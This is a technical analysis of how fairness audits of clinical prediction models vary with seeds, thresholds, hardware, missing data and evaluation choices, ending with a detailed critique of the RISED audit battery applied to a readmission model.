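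Ordinary sampling error explains much of the variation for a fixed model. Suppose a sample has two groups of 500 patients, and in each group the model flags 18% and 12% return to hospital. The standard error of the gap in selection rates is then about 2.4 percentage points. The gap in true positive rates depends on only the 60 patients per group who return. If the model flags half of them, the standard error of that gap is about 9 points, so a model with no true gap would quite often show a gap of 10 points or more.

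A default run of AIF360, Aequitas or Fairlearn would not show this spread, though Fairlearn's optional bootstrap can estimate it for a fixed model. To see the spread from new training data as well, the user has to write a loop around the toolkit:

```python
results = []
for seed in range(50):
    train, test = split_by_patient(stays, seed)
    model = fit(train, seed)
    score = model.predict_proba(test[features])[:, 1]
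    for t in (0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25):
        gap = equalized_odds_difference(
            test.returned, score >= t,
            sensitive_features=test.race)
        results.append((seed, t, gap))
```

Fairlearn supplies the metric, but the hospital would have to write `split_by_patient` and `fit` itself. The loop returns 200 gaps, 50 for each threshold. If the split is fixed and only the training seed changes, the spread in the gaps shows the effect of training alone.

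Repeating random splits can't correct a problem that affects all of them. *Whence Is A Model Fair?* (2025) argues that a randomly chosen test set is likely to share the biases of the training set, even when those biases come from past practices that won't recur. It proposes choosing the test data by propensity score matching, which pairs people from different groups who are similar in other respects. But a matched test set only compares similar patients in A and B, and the hospital also needs to know what will happen to its actual patients.

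### Training the model again

Training a neural network involves chance even when the data stay the same, because the network starts from random weights and sees the training cases in a random order. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained a small network 50 times on a fixed split of US census data to predict income. Overall performance changed little from run to run, but the average odds gap between men and women varied a lot.

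They then fixed one source of randomness at a time. When the runs shared an order of cases but had different starting weights, their gaps rose and fell almost together during training, with an average correlation of 0.94. The correlation was 0.04 for runs with the same starting weights but different orders, so the order of the cases caused nearly all the variation. They found the same pattern when predicting employment and when training a model to recognise smiles in photographs.

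High-income women were the least common group in the data, and the share of them whose predictions changed during the later stages of training was almost twice that of any other group. Ganesh and colleagues also found that one extra pass through the data in a carefully chosen order reduced the gap about as well as some mitigation methods did, and that a different order widened it with little loss of overall accuracy. A developer could use this to make a model look fairer just before an audit.

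They also found a way to estimate the variation from a single training run. The gaps at successive stages of one run had nearly the same distribution as the gaps at the end of 200 separate runs. A user who saves the model after each pass through the data can audit every saved version with any of the toolkits, which takes far less computation than training 50 models. This works for neural networks, but not for a logistic regression that runs until it reaches its single best solution.

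*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) tested speech models across six training seeds. For Black speakers, the worst-served group, the spread in results was 2.7 times as wide as the bootstrap interval from a single run. Fairlearn's intervals also leave out variation between training runs because they keep the model fixed.

*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) reports separate results for three seeds, measured on test records that a simulated attacker had altered to cause errors. These are the gaps for two models with ordinary training, in percentage points:

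| Model | Seed | Gap in selection rates | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0 | 23.1 | 10.5 |
| Logistic regression | 1 | 24.7 | 19.4 |
| Logistic regression | 2 | 23.8 | 12.0 |
| Small neural network | 0 | 23.5 | 3.2 |
| Small neural network | 1 | 25.8 | 12.3 |
| Small neural network | 2 | 23.4 | 3.9 |

The gap in selection rates hardly changed across seeds, while the gap in true positive rates nearly doubled for one model and almost quadrupled for the other. Seed 1 gave the widest gaps for both models, which suggests that the seed also changed the split, and that the people in the split mattered more than the training. For a logistic regression trained to limit the gap in selection rates, the gap in true positive rates even changed sign, from −6.5 points for one seed to +3.1 for another and −4.8 for the third. A single AIF360 run could therefore have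 shown either group as the disadvantaged one.

In other experiments, changing the random seed had little or no effect. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tested corrections applied to the output of a vendor's early warning system and repeated the analysis with 20 seeds. For gender and residency, every group's rates were identical in all 20 runs. For age, only the smallest group's rates changed, and its false positive rate moved by 0.005. Even that group had 778 people, and other groups had thousands. The correction also chose which group to favour from the group sizes, which do not depend on the seed. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026), variation between seeds was small compared with the differences between methods on every data set but one. That data set had only 400 test rows and, in one group, between 38 and 151 people with a positive outcome.

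These results can be reconciled because seeds matter most when training involves a lot of randomness, the groups are small, and the metric uses only people with a particular outcome. The last two conditions apply to the readmission model, because its test set contains only 50 returning patients from subgroup B and the hospital cares most about the true positive rate.

The hospital will use one finished model, though, and that model's gap is uncertain only because the test data are limited, not because training runs vary. Variation between runs matters when the hospital retrains the model, since the old audit may not apply to the new version. It also matters if the developer tried 50 seeds and submitted the model with the smallest gap, because some of that model's advantage was probably luck on the data used to choose it. A fresh test set would reveal this.

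### Decisions about individuals

The gap between groups can stay the same across training runs even when decisions about individual patients change. If one run flags 70 patients from subgroup B and the next flags a different 70, the subgroup's selection rate stays the same, although many patients have gained or lost a place in the care programme.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured this with "self-consistency", the probability that two models from the same training process agree about a person. They drew 101 new training sets by resampling the original one, trained a model on each and applied all 101 models to the same test cases. If B₁ models flag a person and B₀ don't, out of B in total, then

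self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / [B(B − 1)].

The value is 1 if all the models agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly. With 101 models, a value of 0.7 means that about 18 disagree with the majority. Cooper and colleagues used random forests, which combine many decision trees, on the COMPAS data, and about half of the people scored below 0.7. For nearly a quarter, the models were split almost evenly, so the decision depended on which model was used. Even so, the average differences in error rates between racial groups were fairly small.

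Cooper and colleagues' remedy was to combine the models and make no prediction when too few agreed. In the Adult data, the error rate for the people left without a prediction was close to 40%, compared with 17% for typical single models on everyone. But at the agreement level they used, simple voting would leave almost half of the people in COMPAS without a prediction. If the same happened at the hospital, nurses or doctors would have to decide about a large share of its patients.

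Cooper and colleagues also claim that most benchmark data sets are close to fair once researchers account for this arbitrariness. With logistic regression on COMPAS, for example, false positive rates averaged 14.7% for non-white defendants and 12.6% for white defendants. One exception was an older version of the Adult data, where false negative rates averaged 11.6% for men and 5.3% for women.

The claim applies to averages over many models and to combined models, so it gives little reassurance about a single model with a large gap. It also doesn't overturn the ProPublica analysis, because ProPublica examined the scores COMPAS gave defendants, while Cooper and colleagues trained their own models on the same people's records. Their finding is a better argument against studies that train a few models on a small data set and then claim that a mitigation method made them fair.

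None of the three toolkits reports self-consistency. A user could train the 101 models, calculate each patient's self-consistency and pass the results to Fairlearn's MetricFrame with a short function that counts how many values fall below 0.7. The output would show whether arbitrary decisions are more common in one subgroup.

### The same model on different hardware

A finished model can give slightly different scores on different computers because processors round numbers differently. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, kept the model, records, threshold and audit code fixed and varied only how the computer ran the model. One of their four tasks uses the same diabetes data as the readmission example, with a test set of 19,938 stays and a threshold meant to flag the top 10% by risk. The other three tasks concern income, employment and mortgage lending.

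Changing only the arithmetic had very little effect. With standard 32-bit arithmetic on three kinds of graphics processor, a language model with 4 billion parameters made all 204,204 decisions the same way as in the high-precision reference run. A faster, less precise format changed 41 decisions on one processor and 39 on another, and only about 22 people were affected on both. No audit verdict changed in the planned tests. When Zhang and Chu added survey weights, one gap rose from 0.04999 to 0.0501 and crossed their limit of 0.05, but it was already so close that almost any increase would have put it over.

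More aggressive shortcuts, which can also round the model's stored weights, had larger effects. In an 8-bit format, a language model with 24 billion parameters selected 54% of people in the employment task, up from 45% in the reference run. Its gap in selection rates between men and women fell from 0.057 to 0.042, so it passed where the reference run had failed. But when Zhang and Chu made the 8-bit version select the same number of people as the reference, it failed again. The 8-bit format had mainly changed how many people the model selected, much as a lower threshold would have.

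Sampling uncertainty was a good predictor of which verdicts would change. The faster configurations changed eight of the 22 pass/fail verdicts whose sampling interval included the limit, and none of the 58 whose interval excluded it. Most of this comparison was exploratory, but Zhang and Chu set the rule for the larger language model in advance and saw the same pattern. A hospital that runs Fairlearn with bootstrap intervals can therefore identify the fragile verdicts without buying more hardware. It should still audit the model in the configuration it plans to use, because none of the toolkits can detect that the predictions came from a different one.

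### Moving the threshold

Gaps can shrink, grow or change direction as the threshold moves, and experiments on real data show how large these changes can be. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* compares two thresholds for an ordinary model trained on a version of the Adult data with altered base rates. One is the default of 0.5, and the other, about 0.22, maximizes the true positive rate minus the false positive rate on validation data.

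| | Threshold 0.22 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78% | 84% |
| Gap in selection rates | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Equalized odds gap | 0.28 | 0.39 |

The model looks much fairer at a threshold of 0.5 when judged by selection rates, but fairer at 0.22 when judged by equalized odds. The differences between thresholds are several times larger than the variation between seeds, which was at most 0.03 for any of these gaps. An analyst who retrained the model many times but always used 0.5 would report a precise answer and still miss most of the variation in the gaps.

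Many analysts use 0.5 because it is the usual cut-off in scikit-learn for turning a classifier's probabilities into labels. For some models this makes an audit almost meaningless, because a model that selects almost nobody can't have a large difference in selection rates between large groups. At 0.5, Zhang and Chu's smaller language model selected about 71 of the 75,763 people in the employment task (0.094%), although 45% were employed. A readmission model for patients with an average risk of 11% could have the same problem.

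Ning and colleagues found less variation when they plotted the number of people a COMPAS model had to flag to find one who reoffended. Across thresholds, the largest difference between groups was about one person. That difference can matter, because needing to flag three people instead of two means that precision is 33% instead of 50%. They trained and evaluated the model on the same 5,278 people, so the plot may not show how it would perform on new defendants.

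The hospital can make a similar plot with any of the three toolkits. The plot only needs to cover the thresholds for 150 to 270 places, because that is the range in which a change in the gap would affect a decision.

### Missing and mistaken records

Analysts often discard incomplete records before an audit. Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues examined this practice in *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019), using the Adult and COMPAS data sets and the passenger list of the *Titanic*. In Adult, about 6% of people have no recorded occupation. Values weren't missing purely at random in any of the three data sets, and the gap between groups in favourable outcomes was usually smaller among the incomplete rows than among the complete ones. Deleting the incomplete rows therefore tended to make the data look less fair.

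At the time, AIF360 and Aequitas either removed incomplete rows or expected the user to have done so. The resulting audit covers only people with complete records. For its care programme, a hospital also has to score patients with incomplete records, such as someone who arrived unconscious and whose history nobody could obtain. The hospital could run the audit once on complete records, once with "missing" as its own category, and once with estimated values filled in. If the gap between groups differs much across the three runs, the audit result depends partly on how the hospital handles missing data.

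Wrong labels are harder to detect because the record looks complete. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) used models trained on 14 data sets to calculate how far parity metrics could be from their true values under different amounts of measurement bias. Even a small amount of bias could make the measured value uninformative. Demographic parity was less sensitive to bias than metrics that use outcomes. Equalized odds was more sensitive than the false positive or false negative rate alone because it takes the larger of the two gaps. When the recorded outcomes were biased, comparisons of precision were more sensitive than comparisons of error rates.

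The readmission example shows why. The model flagged 20 of the 50 patients in subgroup B who returned, a true positive rate of 40%, compared with 50% in A. Suppose ten more patients from B had returned, but to a different hospital. If the model had flagged none of them, B's actual true positive rate would be 20 out of 60, and the gap would grow from 10 to 17 percentage points. If it had flagged all ten, the rate would be 30 out of 60, and there would be no gap. The selection rate would be 14% in either case.

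These are extreme cases, as are the upper bounds in *The Fragility of Fairness*. A user who changed labels at random and reran a toolkit would usually see much smaller shifts. But errors in hospital records aren't random if patients from one subgroup are more likely to go elsewhere, so the hospital should test the error patterns it has reason to suspect. By default, all three toolkits treat every label as correct.

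### Other hospitals and later years

The experiments above provide little evidence about whether a result would hold at another site. Much of the data comes from a narrow range of places. Zhang and Chu, for instance, used 2018 California records for three of their four tasks. An audit that pools several hospitals can hide a large gap at one of them. Fairlearn's control features can separate the gaps by site or by year of admission. A stricter test is to train the model on all but one hospital and audit it on the one left out, repeating this for each hospital. To test for change over time, a hospital can train the model on earlier years and audit it on the most recent one.

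Ehyaei and colleagues offer a method for hospitals that have no data from the new setting. They calculate the largest gap the model could have on any population within a distance δ of the test data:

worst-case gap = max |gap(Q)| over all populations Q with W(Q, P) ≤ δ.

P is the test data and W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the records in one population would have to move to match another. The possible increase in the gap depends heavily on how many people lie close to the decision boundary. Under a common version of the distance, it grows roughly with δ² if there is an empty margin around the boundary, and with δ to the power of 2/3 if people lie right up to it. For δ = 0.01, these are 0.0001 and about 0.05, before multiplying by constants that depend on the data. Care programmes are likely to be closer to the second case because patients' risks usually vary smoothly,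 with no empty band around the cut-off.

Ehyaei and colleagues repeatedly trained models on 1,000 records from the home loan data and compared the worst-case figure with the gap on the full data set. The worst-case figure was usually larger, as a safeguard should be. However, the method assumes that the size of each group and its base rate stay the same. The guarantee would therefore not cover a second hospital where more patients from subgroup B return, however large δ is. Someone also has to choose δ, and the test data alone can't show how different next year's patients will be.

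### Preparing the data and choosing whom to compare

Analysts also make dozens of small decisions before they run a toolkit. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) tested many of these together using a "multiverse analysis", which repeats a study under every combination of reasonable choices. Their models predicted which low-income Americans had public health insurance. Nine decisions, including how to group ages, which type of model to train and where to put the cut-off, gave 61,440 combinations. The researchers measured each combination with Fairlearn's equalized odds difference, and the results covered the whole range from 0 to 1.

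The method of splitting the data accounted for 38% of the variance, its interaction with the cut-off for another 31%, and the cut-off alone for 8%. The type of model mattered much less. More accurate models didn't reliably have larger or smaller gaps, so developers may often be able to find a fairer model without giving up accuracy.

Simson and colleagues then kept each model fixed and evaluated it in 28 ways. They compared either all racial groups with one another or white people with everyone else, kept or dropped small groups, and used either the full test data or a subset, such as Los Angeles or San Francisco. For 94.5% of the models, the largest and smallest gaps differed by at least 0.9.

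This is by far the largest instability in any of these experiments, and tiny groups are probably the main reason. A gap of 0.9 means that the true or false positive rate is at least 90% in one group and at most 10% in another. The smallest racial group made up 0.01% of the data. If a test set includes two insured people from such a group, their true positive rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Fairlearn's default compares the highest rate with the lowest, so those two people can determine the gap reported for the whole test set. Merging the small groups makes the figure more stable but can hide harm to one of them. Subgroup counts and intervals next to the gap would let a reader see which problem they have.

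Results also vary between data sets. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) present FairGround, a collection of 44 data sets ranging from 118 to more than 3 million rows. They trained 5,440 models by combining 136 pairings of data and protected attributes with seven mitigation methods, an ordinary baseline and five seeds and splits. The gaps in selection rates and in equalized odds again ranged from 0 to 1. No mitigation method was consistently best, and many runs changed a metric by no more than 0.01. One of the best predictors of how well each method worked was how easily a model could infer the protected attribute from the other features. A hospital therefore can't assume that a method that did well on the Adult data set will work for predicting readmissions. It has to repeat the comparison on its own data, which Aequitas Flow can largely automate.

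A developer who tries many ways of evaluating a model can report only the flattering result, which Simson and colleagues call "fairness hacking". They examined two models with equalized odds gaps of 0.64 and 1.00 under their standard evaluation, and for each model they found another evaluation that gave a gap of zero. Zhang and Chu propose that auditors declare the groups, weights, tests and hardware settings before seeing any scores, then report the full range of verdicts separately from the sampling uncertainty. For the readmission model, the hospital could write down in advance the subgroups it will compare, the smallest group it will report, the number of seeds, and the thresholds for 150 and 270 places.

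## RISED: one battery of tests applied to ten data sets

Bellibatlu and colleagues use RISED to fix in advance many of the choices that can change an audit's result: the measures, the thresholds to compare, a limit for each measure and the rule that turns a measurement into a verdict. In the current version of their paper, dated 30 May 2026, they apply the battery to seven clinical data sets and three others on credit and income. One of the clinical sets is the diabetes data used in the readmission example.

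### The five tests

Reliability measures encoding stability. The user chooses a set of perturbations, which are changes to the input data that should leave the decision alone, such as a switch of laboratory units. The software scores every patient twice, before and after each perturbation φ, and counts the changed decisions:

flip rate(φ) = (patients whose decision changes under φ) / (all patients)

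The main figure, PSS (called JSS in an earlier version of the paper), is the average flip rate over all the perturbations. RISED also reports the rank correlation between the old and new scores, which shows whether a perturbation reordered the patients or only moved a few of them across the threshold.

Inclusivity covers subgroup parity and calibration. Its headline figure is the AUC of the best-ranked subgroup minus the AUC of the worst-ranked one. For calibration, the software sorts each subgroup's patients into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the observed rate:

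calibration error in subgroup g = Σ (share of g in bin b) × |observed rate in b − average score in b|

Sensitivity is based on the threshold flip rate (TFR), the share of decisions that change when the threshold moves. The software compares a reference threshold, 0.5 by default, with 17 thresholds from 0.10 to 0.90 and reports the largest TFR. It also counts the patients who score within 0.05 of the reference threshold.

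The Equity tests check whether a model's scores match people's need. The user supplies a measure of need, such as a count of chronic illnesses, and the software calculates its rank correlation with the scores. It also subtracts each subgroup's average need from its average score, so a negative result means the model underestimates that subgroup's need.

Deployability combines latency with the consistency of explanations. The software measures latency as the mean time of repeated runs over the whole test set. It then uses SHAP, which divides a score among the features that produced it, to find the most influential feature for each patient. Explanation consistency is the share of patients for whom that feature is among the three most influential overall.

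| RISED test | Measure | Default limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | PSS | Below 5% |
| Reliability | Rank correlation after each perturbation | At least 0.95 |
| Inclusivity | Highest subgroup AUC minus lowest | At most 0.05 |
| Inclusivity | Calibration error in each subgroup | At most 0.10 |
| Sensitivity | Largest TFR | At most 10% |
| Sensitivity | Share of patients within 0.05 of the threshold | At most 15% |
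| Equity | Rank correlation of score and need | At least 0.70, not binding |
| Equity | Average score minus average need | Within ±0.10, not binding |
| Deployability | Mean time to score the test set | At most 500 milliseconds |
| Deployability | Explanation consistency | At least 0.80 |

Bellibatlu and colleagues call the limits "literature-grounded" in the abstract, but they concede that no study links a particular flip rate to harm. They borrowed the 5% limit from a common tolerance for decision errors in clinical prediction. The limit for explanation consistency was 0.50 in an earlier version of the paper and is now stricter. The model in the main example scores 0.86, which passes both the old and new limits.

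### From a measurement to a verdict

For PSS, the AUC gap and the largest TFR, the software draws 1,000 bootstrap samples from the test set, recalculates the measure on each and forms a 95% interval. The verdict rule is simple:

- pass if the whole interval is on the acceptable side of the limit
- fail if the whole interval is on the wrong side
- inconclusive if the interval includes the limit

Aequitas has no such combined rule.

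The intervals are "bias-corrected and accelerated", or BCa. An ordinary bootstrap interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resampled values. BCa replaces those two percentiles with

Φ(z₀ + (z₀ + z) / (1 − a(z₀ + z))), for z = −1.96 and z = 1.96,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The correction z₀ depends on how many resampled values fall below the original estimate. The acceleration a depends on how the estimate changes when the software leaves out one patient at a time. If both are zero, the formula gives the ordinary percentiles. The adjustment matters most for measures near 0 or 1, where ordinary bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow.

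Running many tests also raises the chance that at least one gives a false alarm. Bellibatlu and colleagues use the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which orders the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with 0.05/(m − k + 1). Eight of the ten measures can block a release, so m is 8, and the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/8 (0.00625), the next below 0.05/7, and so on. A fail counts only if both the interval and the corrected p-value support it.

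The published p-values don't fit this description. In every row of the paper's list, the hypothesis under test is that the model breaches the limit, so a small p-value should favour a pass. It does for rank correlation, latency and explanation consistency, but PSS and TFR also have p-values below 0.001 and both fail. The share of patients near the threshold is 3.6% in a test set of 2,000, far below its limit of 15%, so its p-value should be small, but it is 0.43. The intervals alone give the same verdicts, so the confusion doesn't change the results. A hospital could reasonably use the interval rule and skip the correction, because a model has to pass every binding test, and extra tests don't make it easier for a bad model to pass.

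The recommended sample size is also too small. Bellibatlu and colleagues estimate that it takes about 3,500 patients to detect a TFR one percentage point above the 10% limit. With that many, the 95% interval extends about one point either side of the estimate, so the test would detect the excess only about half the time. A hospital would need more than 7,000 patients to detect it 80% of the time, which is the usual standard.

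### Results

The main example uses 10,000 synthetic patients. Bellibatlu and colleagues generated an outcome from the patients' features plus some noise, labelled the top 30% as positive, trained a model on 8,000 patients and tested it on the rest. The model was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. They kept the same settings for the other clinical data sets. These are the results for four of the seven, with 95% intervals in brackets:

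| Data set | Test cases | AUC | PSS | AUC gap | Largest TFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic patients | 2,000 | 0.961 | 6.4% (5.8 to 7.0), fail | 0.059 (0.042 to 0.066), inconclusive | 19.9% (18.3 to 21.7), fail |
| Cleveland heart disease, 1989 | 61 | 0.867 | 7.8% (4.1 to 12.3), inconclusive | 0.118 (no stable interval), inconclusive | 34.4% (22.8 to 45.9), fail |
| Diabetes 130, readmission | 19,899 | 0.636 | 0.04% (0.02 to 0.06), pass | 0.262 (0.110 to 0.346), fail | 49.1% (48.5 to 49.8), fail |
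| NHIS 2024, heart disease | 1,950 | 0.836 | 1.1% (0.8 to 1.5), pass | 0.328 (0.248 to 0.718), fail | 22.5% (20.5 to 24.3), fail |

The National Health Interview Survey (NHIS) asks a sample of American adults about their health. Its 2023 edition, with 27,114 usable records, produced the same pattern of verdicts as the 2024 edition. BRFSS 2024, a telephone survey, had the worst threshold result, with a largest TFR of 64.2%. That year's questionnaire had dropped the questions on high blood pressure and cholesterol. The verdicts for NHANES 2021–2023, which includes laboratory tests, were inconclusive. Bellibatlu and colleagues report that the pattern recurred on the credit and income data, and conclude that the framework is not limited to medicine.

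None of the seven clinical models passed the whole battery, but latency was never the reason. The limit was 500 milliseconds, and scoring on a laptop took 1.4 milliseconds for the synthetic test set, 0.6 for the heart disease set, 1.1 for NHIS 2024 and 6.6 for the 19,899 diabetes stays. These times cover only the model's calculation, not the time to fetch a patient's record.

The paper's claim that verdicts become more severe as the features get worse is based on comparing NHANES with BRFSS. This comparison is weak evidence because the surveys differ in other ways too. NHANES had only 4,096 usable records, about a tenth as many as BRFSS, and small test sets make inconclusive verdicts more likely. BRFSS also lost about 90% of its 457,670 records in cleaning, so its result may not hold for people with incomplete answers. A better test would be to remove the blood pressure and cholesterol columns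 from one data set and run the battery before and after.

Bellibatlu and colleagues also trained two other types of model on the synthetic patients:

| Model | AUC | PSS | AUC gap | Largest TFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.961 | 6.4% | 0.059 | 19.9% |
| Logistic regression | 0.963 | 2.7% | 0.056 | 18.6% |
| Random forest | 0.955 | 1.9% | 0.068 | 30.6% |

They read this as evidence that Reliability depends on the type of model, while the other two failures come from the data. The table supports the claim about Reliability better than the claim about the other two. An AUC gap of 0.059 is inconclusive under their rule, so three similar gaps don't establish a failure. The largest TFR also varies by a factor of 1.6 between models with nearly the same AUC. A random forest averages hundreds of trees, which tends to pull scores away from 0 and 1, so more of them fall within the sweep's range.

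Finally, they ran Fairlearn on the XGBoost model, with race as the sensitive feature. The demographic parity difference was 0.086 and the equalized odds difference was 0.113. Fairlearn's race-only AUC gap of 0.031 would have been within RISED's limit of 0.05, but RISED's own figure of 0.059 exceeded it.

### Why so many models fail on thresholds

TFR, the difference between two selection rates, is also the share of scores that lie between the two thresholds. That share can only grow as the second threshold moves further from the first, so the largest TFR always occurs at one end of the sweep. On the synthetic patients it occurred at 0.10. The 15 thresholds in between have no effect on the verdict, which depends only on

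largest TFR = the larger of P(0.1 ≤ S < 0.5) and P(0.5 ≤ S < 0.9).

To stay within the limit, a model can put at most 10% of patients in each range, so at least 80% must score below 0.1 or at 0.9 or above. When the outcome is common, a calibrated model can do this only if it predicts the outcome with near certainty for four patients in five. Even the synthetic models, with AUCs around 0.96, fall well short of this.

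With rarer outcomes, a model that can't tell people apart can do better on the test than one that can. In the NHIS 2024 data, 7.5% of people have heart disease. A model that gave everyone a score of 0.075 would be calibrated but useless, and it would pass with a largest TFR of zero. The actual model can tell many high-risk people from low-risk ones, so it gives some people scores above 0.1 and fails with a largest TFR of 22.5%. The result also depends on whether the base rate is above or below 0.1. A model that gives every patient a score equal to the base rate passes with a TFR of zero at a hospital where 9% of patients return, but fails with a TFR of 100% at one where 11% return.

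Bellibatlu and colleagues say the default sweep is intentionally wide. The package also reports the largest TFR between 0.30 and 0.70, which they consider the usual range for clinical thresholds. On the synthetic data, moving the threshold to 0.45 changes only 2.0% of decisions and moving it to 0.55 changes 1.6%, so they call the model locally robust but globally sensitive. That description is reasonable and more useful than the fail verdict.

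But the narrower band doesn't suit rare outcomes either. *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction* (2026) evaluates a model at an illustrative threshold of 0.05, half the lowest value in RISED's full sweep. At that threshold, the model finds 50% of the people who have the event, and about 20% of those it flags have it. With a specificity of 98.9%, this means it flags about 1.4% of everyone. At most about 1.4% can therefore score between 0.1 and 0.9, so the model would easily pass RISED's test even if its decisions were very unstable around 0.05.

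Cutting the readmission programme from 270 places to 150 would give a flip rate (TFR) of 8%, which is within the 10% limit. But 44% of the flagged patients would lose their places. The TFR is much lower because it divides by all 1,500 patients, most of whom were never close to being flagged. The hospital should set its own range of thresholds and look at both percentages.

It also needs the result for each subgroup, which RISED's headline TFR doesn't give. The overall figure would be 8% whether subgroup B kept all 70 of its flags or lost every one. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026), a study of models that read chest X-rays, shows why the AUC gap can't replace subgroup results. Two of its models had identical ranked scores, and so identical AUCs in every subgroup, but they missed different shares of positive cases because the researchers set their thresholds by different rules. For 30-day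 readmission, *KAISEN* (2026), which presents another audit tool for clinical risk models, prioritizes equal rates of missed cases across groups. None of RISED's headline measures compares those rates.

### Why the readmission model passes on encoding

The diabetes model has a PSS of 0.0004, so on average a perturbation changed the decision for about 8 of the 19,899 stays. This PSS is 125 times smaller than the limit of 0.05, or about two orders of magnitude, not the "three orders of magnitude" stated in the abstract. The margin is still large, but the choice of threshold probably explains most of it.

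Bellibatlu and colleagues give 0.5 as the reference threshold for the synthetic patients and describe the real-data runs as using the same framework unchanged. Hardly any readmission patient can score that high. The reason follows from the Brier score, the average squared difference between score and outcome, which was 0.096. For a calibrated model,

variance of the scores = p(1 − p) − Brier score,

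where p is the base rate. With about 11% of patients returning, the variance is roughly 0.099 − 0.096 = 0.003. A standard inequality (Cantelli's) then limits the share of patients scoring 0.5 or more to about

0.003 / (0.003 + 0.39²) = 2%,

where 0.39 is the distance from the average score to the threshold. Perturbations can't flip many decisions when nearly all the patients are far below the threshold. A programme that takes 18% of patients would need a much lower threshold, in a part of the range where scores are far more crowded. PSS might be small there as well, but this result provides almost no evidence about it.

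Flip rates have the same weakness in other settings. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) tested how language models that allocate medical care between two people respond to personal facts. When the researchers added that one person was a caregiver, DeepSeek V4 Flash had the study's largest average shift in probability, but only 19% of its choices flipped, compared with 81% for GPT-5-mini. DeepSeek's probabilities often started so far below 0.5 that even a large increase left them below it. The study therefore uses the average shift as its main measure. RISED could report the average change in score next to PSS to reveal instability that doesn't cross the threshold.

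PSS also depends heavily on the mix of perturbations, because it is an average. The synthetic model went through four of them:

| Perturbation | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Random noise of 5% on the features | 9.8% |
| Random noise of 10% on the features | 10.1% |
| Ages multiplied by 1.05 | 2.5% |
| Ages multiplied by 1.06 | 3.4% |

The average is about 6.4%, which fails. It would be 10% with only the two noise tests, and 3% with only the two age tests, which would pass. The two age tests are nearly identical but make up half the score. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that PSS holds only for the chosen set of perturbations and ask users to report which ones they used. Reporting the worst perturbation would be safer, because a hospital that changes its laboratory system will face that one change rather than the average of all four.

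Oddly, doubling the noise hardly changed the flip rate, possibly because of how XGBoost splits yes-or-no columns. By default it can place the split at exactly 1, so a diagnosis that noise has lowered from 1 to 0.98 counts as no diagnosis. If the noise covered those columns, it would erase about half of the recorded diagnoses, however small it was. Scikit-learn's random forests split at the midpoint, 0.5, where a little noise does no harm, and the random forest in the three-model comparison had a PSS of only 1.9%. If this explanation is right, XGBoost failed because of fractional diagnoses, which no hospital would record. Rounding those columns after adding the noise would show whether it is.

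### Which groups produce the AUC gap

The protocol requires reporting subgroups of fewer than 30 patients but excludes them from the verdict. The headline gap for NHIS 2024, 0.328, includes two racial groups with about 14 and 26 people in the test set. At a prevalence of 7.5%, those groups would contain about one and two people with heart disease, respectively. When a group has one positive case, its AUC is the share of the other members who score below that person.

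Without the small groups, the gap is 0.221. That is more than four times the limit of 0.05, so it would probably still fail, but it needs its own interval. Bellibatlu and colleagues say the fail verdict still holds because the lower end of their interval, 0.248, is far above 0.05. That doesn't follow, because they calculated the interval with the small groups included, and it doesn't contain 0.221.

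A minimum of 30 patients isn't enough protection, because the precision of an AUC estimate depends on the number of positive cases. Only 6 of the 1,835 synthetic patients aged 18 to 44 have the outcome. The test set would contain about 367 people of that age, enough for the group to count towards the verdict, but only about one positive case. The wide interval for the diabetes data, from 0.110 to 0.346 in a test set of nearly 20,000 stays, suggests that some group there also has few readmissions, perhaps one of the youngest age bands. Bellibatlu and colleagues say the model ranks patients in some groups almost at random. That may be true, but the gap between the highest and lowest of many noisy values is weak evidence for it.

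Another problem with the synthetic result is that it compares groups from different attributes. The protocol applies the limit of 0.05 to each attribute separately, comparing racial groups with racial groups and age bands with age bands. The reported gap of 0.059 is between patients aged 75 and over, with an AUC of 0.923, and patients whose race is "Other", with an AUC of 0.982. These groups overlap, and ranking is harder among the older patients. About 62% of the patients over 75 have the outcome, against 0.3% of those under 45, so age helps a great deal in ranking patients of mixed ages but very little within a single age band. Even a good model would therefore be expected to have a lower AUC among older patients. The lower AUC may still matter to the hospital, but comparing it with the AUC for a racial group of all ages exaggerates the difference.

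The calibration limit is easier to defend, but it is loose for rare outcomes. In a population where 11% return, a model that scored everyone at 0.02 would pass with a calibration error of 0.09, even though it would understate the average risk more than fivefold.

### What the need correlation measures

Bellibatlu and colleagues calculated the need correlation twice for each data set, with the outcome label as the measure of need and with something else:

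| Data set | Label as need | Other measure of need |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic patients | 0.732 | 0.599 (chronic illness index) |
| Heart disease | 0.633 | −0.383 (cholesterol) |
| Diabetes 130 | 0.149 | 0.762 (earlier inpatient stays) |
| NHIS 2024 | 0.307 | 0.505 (general health) |

On the synthetic and diabetes data, whether the model reaches 0.70 depends on the choice of measure. The cholesterol result is negative because many older patients take cholesterol-lowering drugs, and the paper includes it as an example of a bad measure. The high figure for earlier inpatient stays is also misleading, since the model uses them as a feature. For these reasons the test is only a diagnostic, and the software issues a warning if the user enters the outcome label as the measure of need.

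The warning is well founded, because a correlation with the label contains no information about need. If scores have few ties, it works out as

correlation = (AUC − ½) × √(12p(1 − p)).

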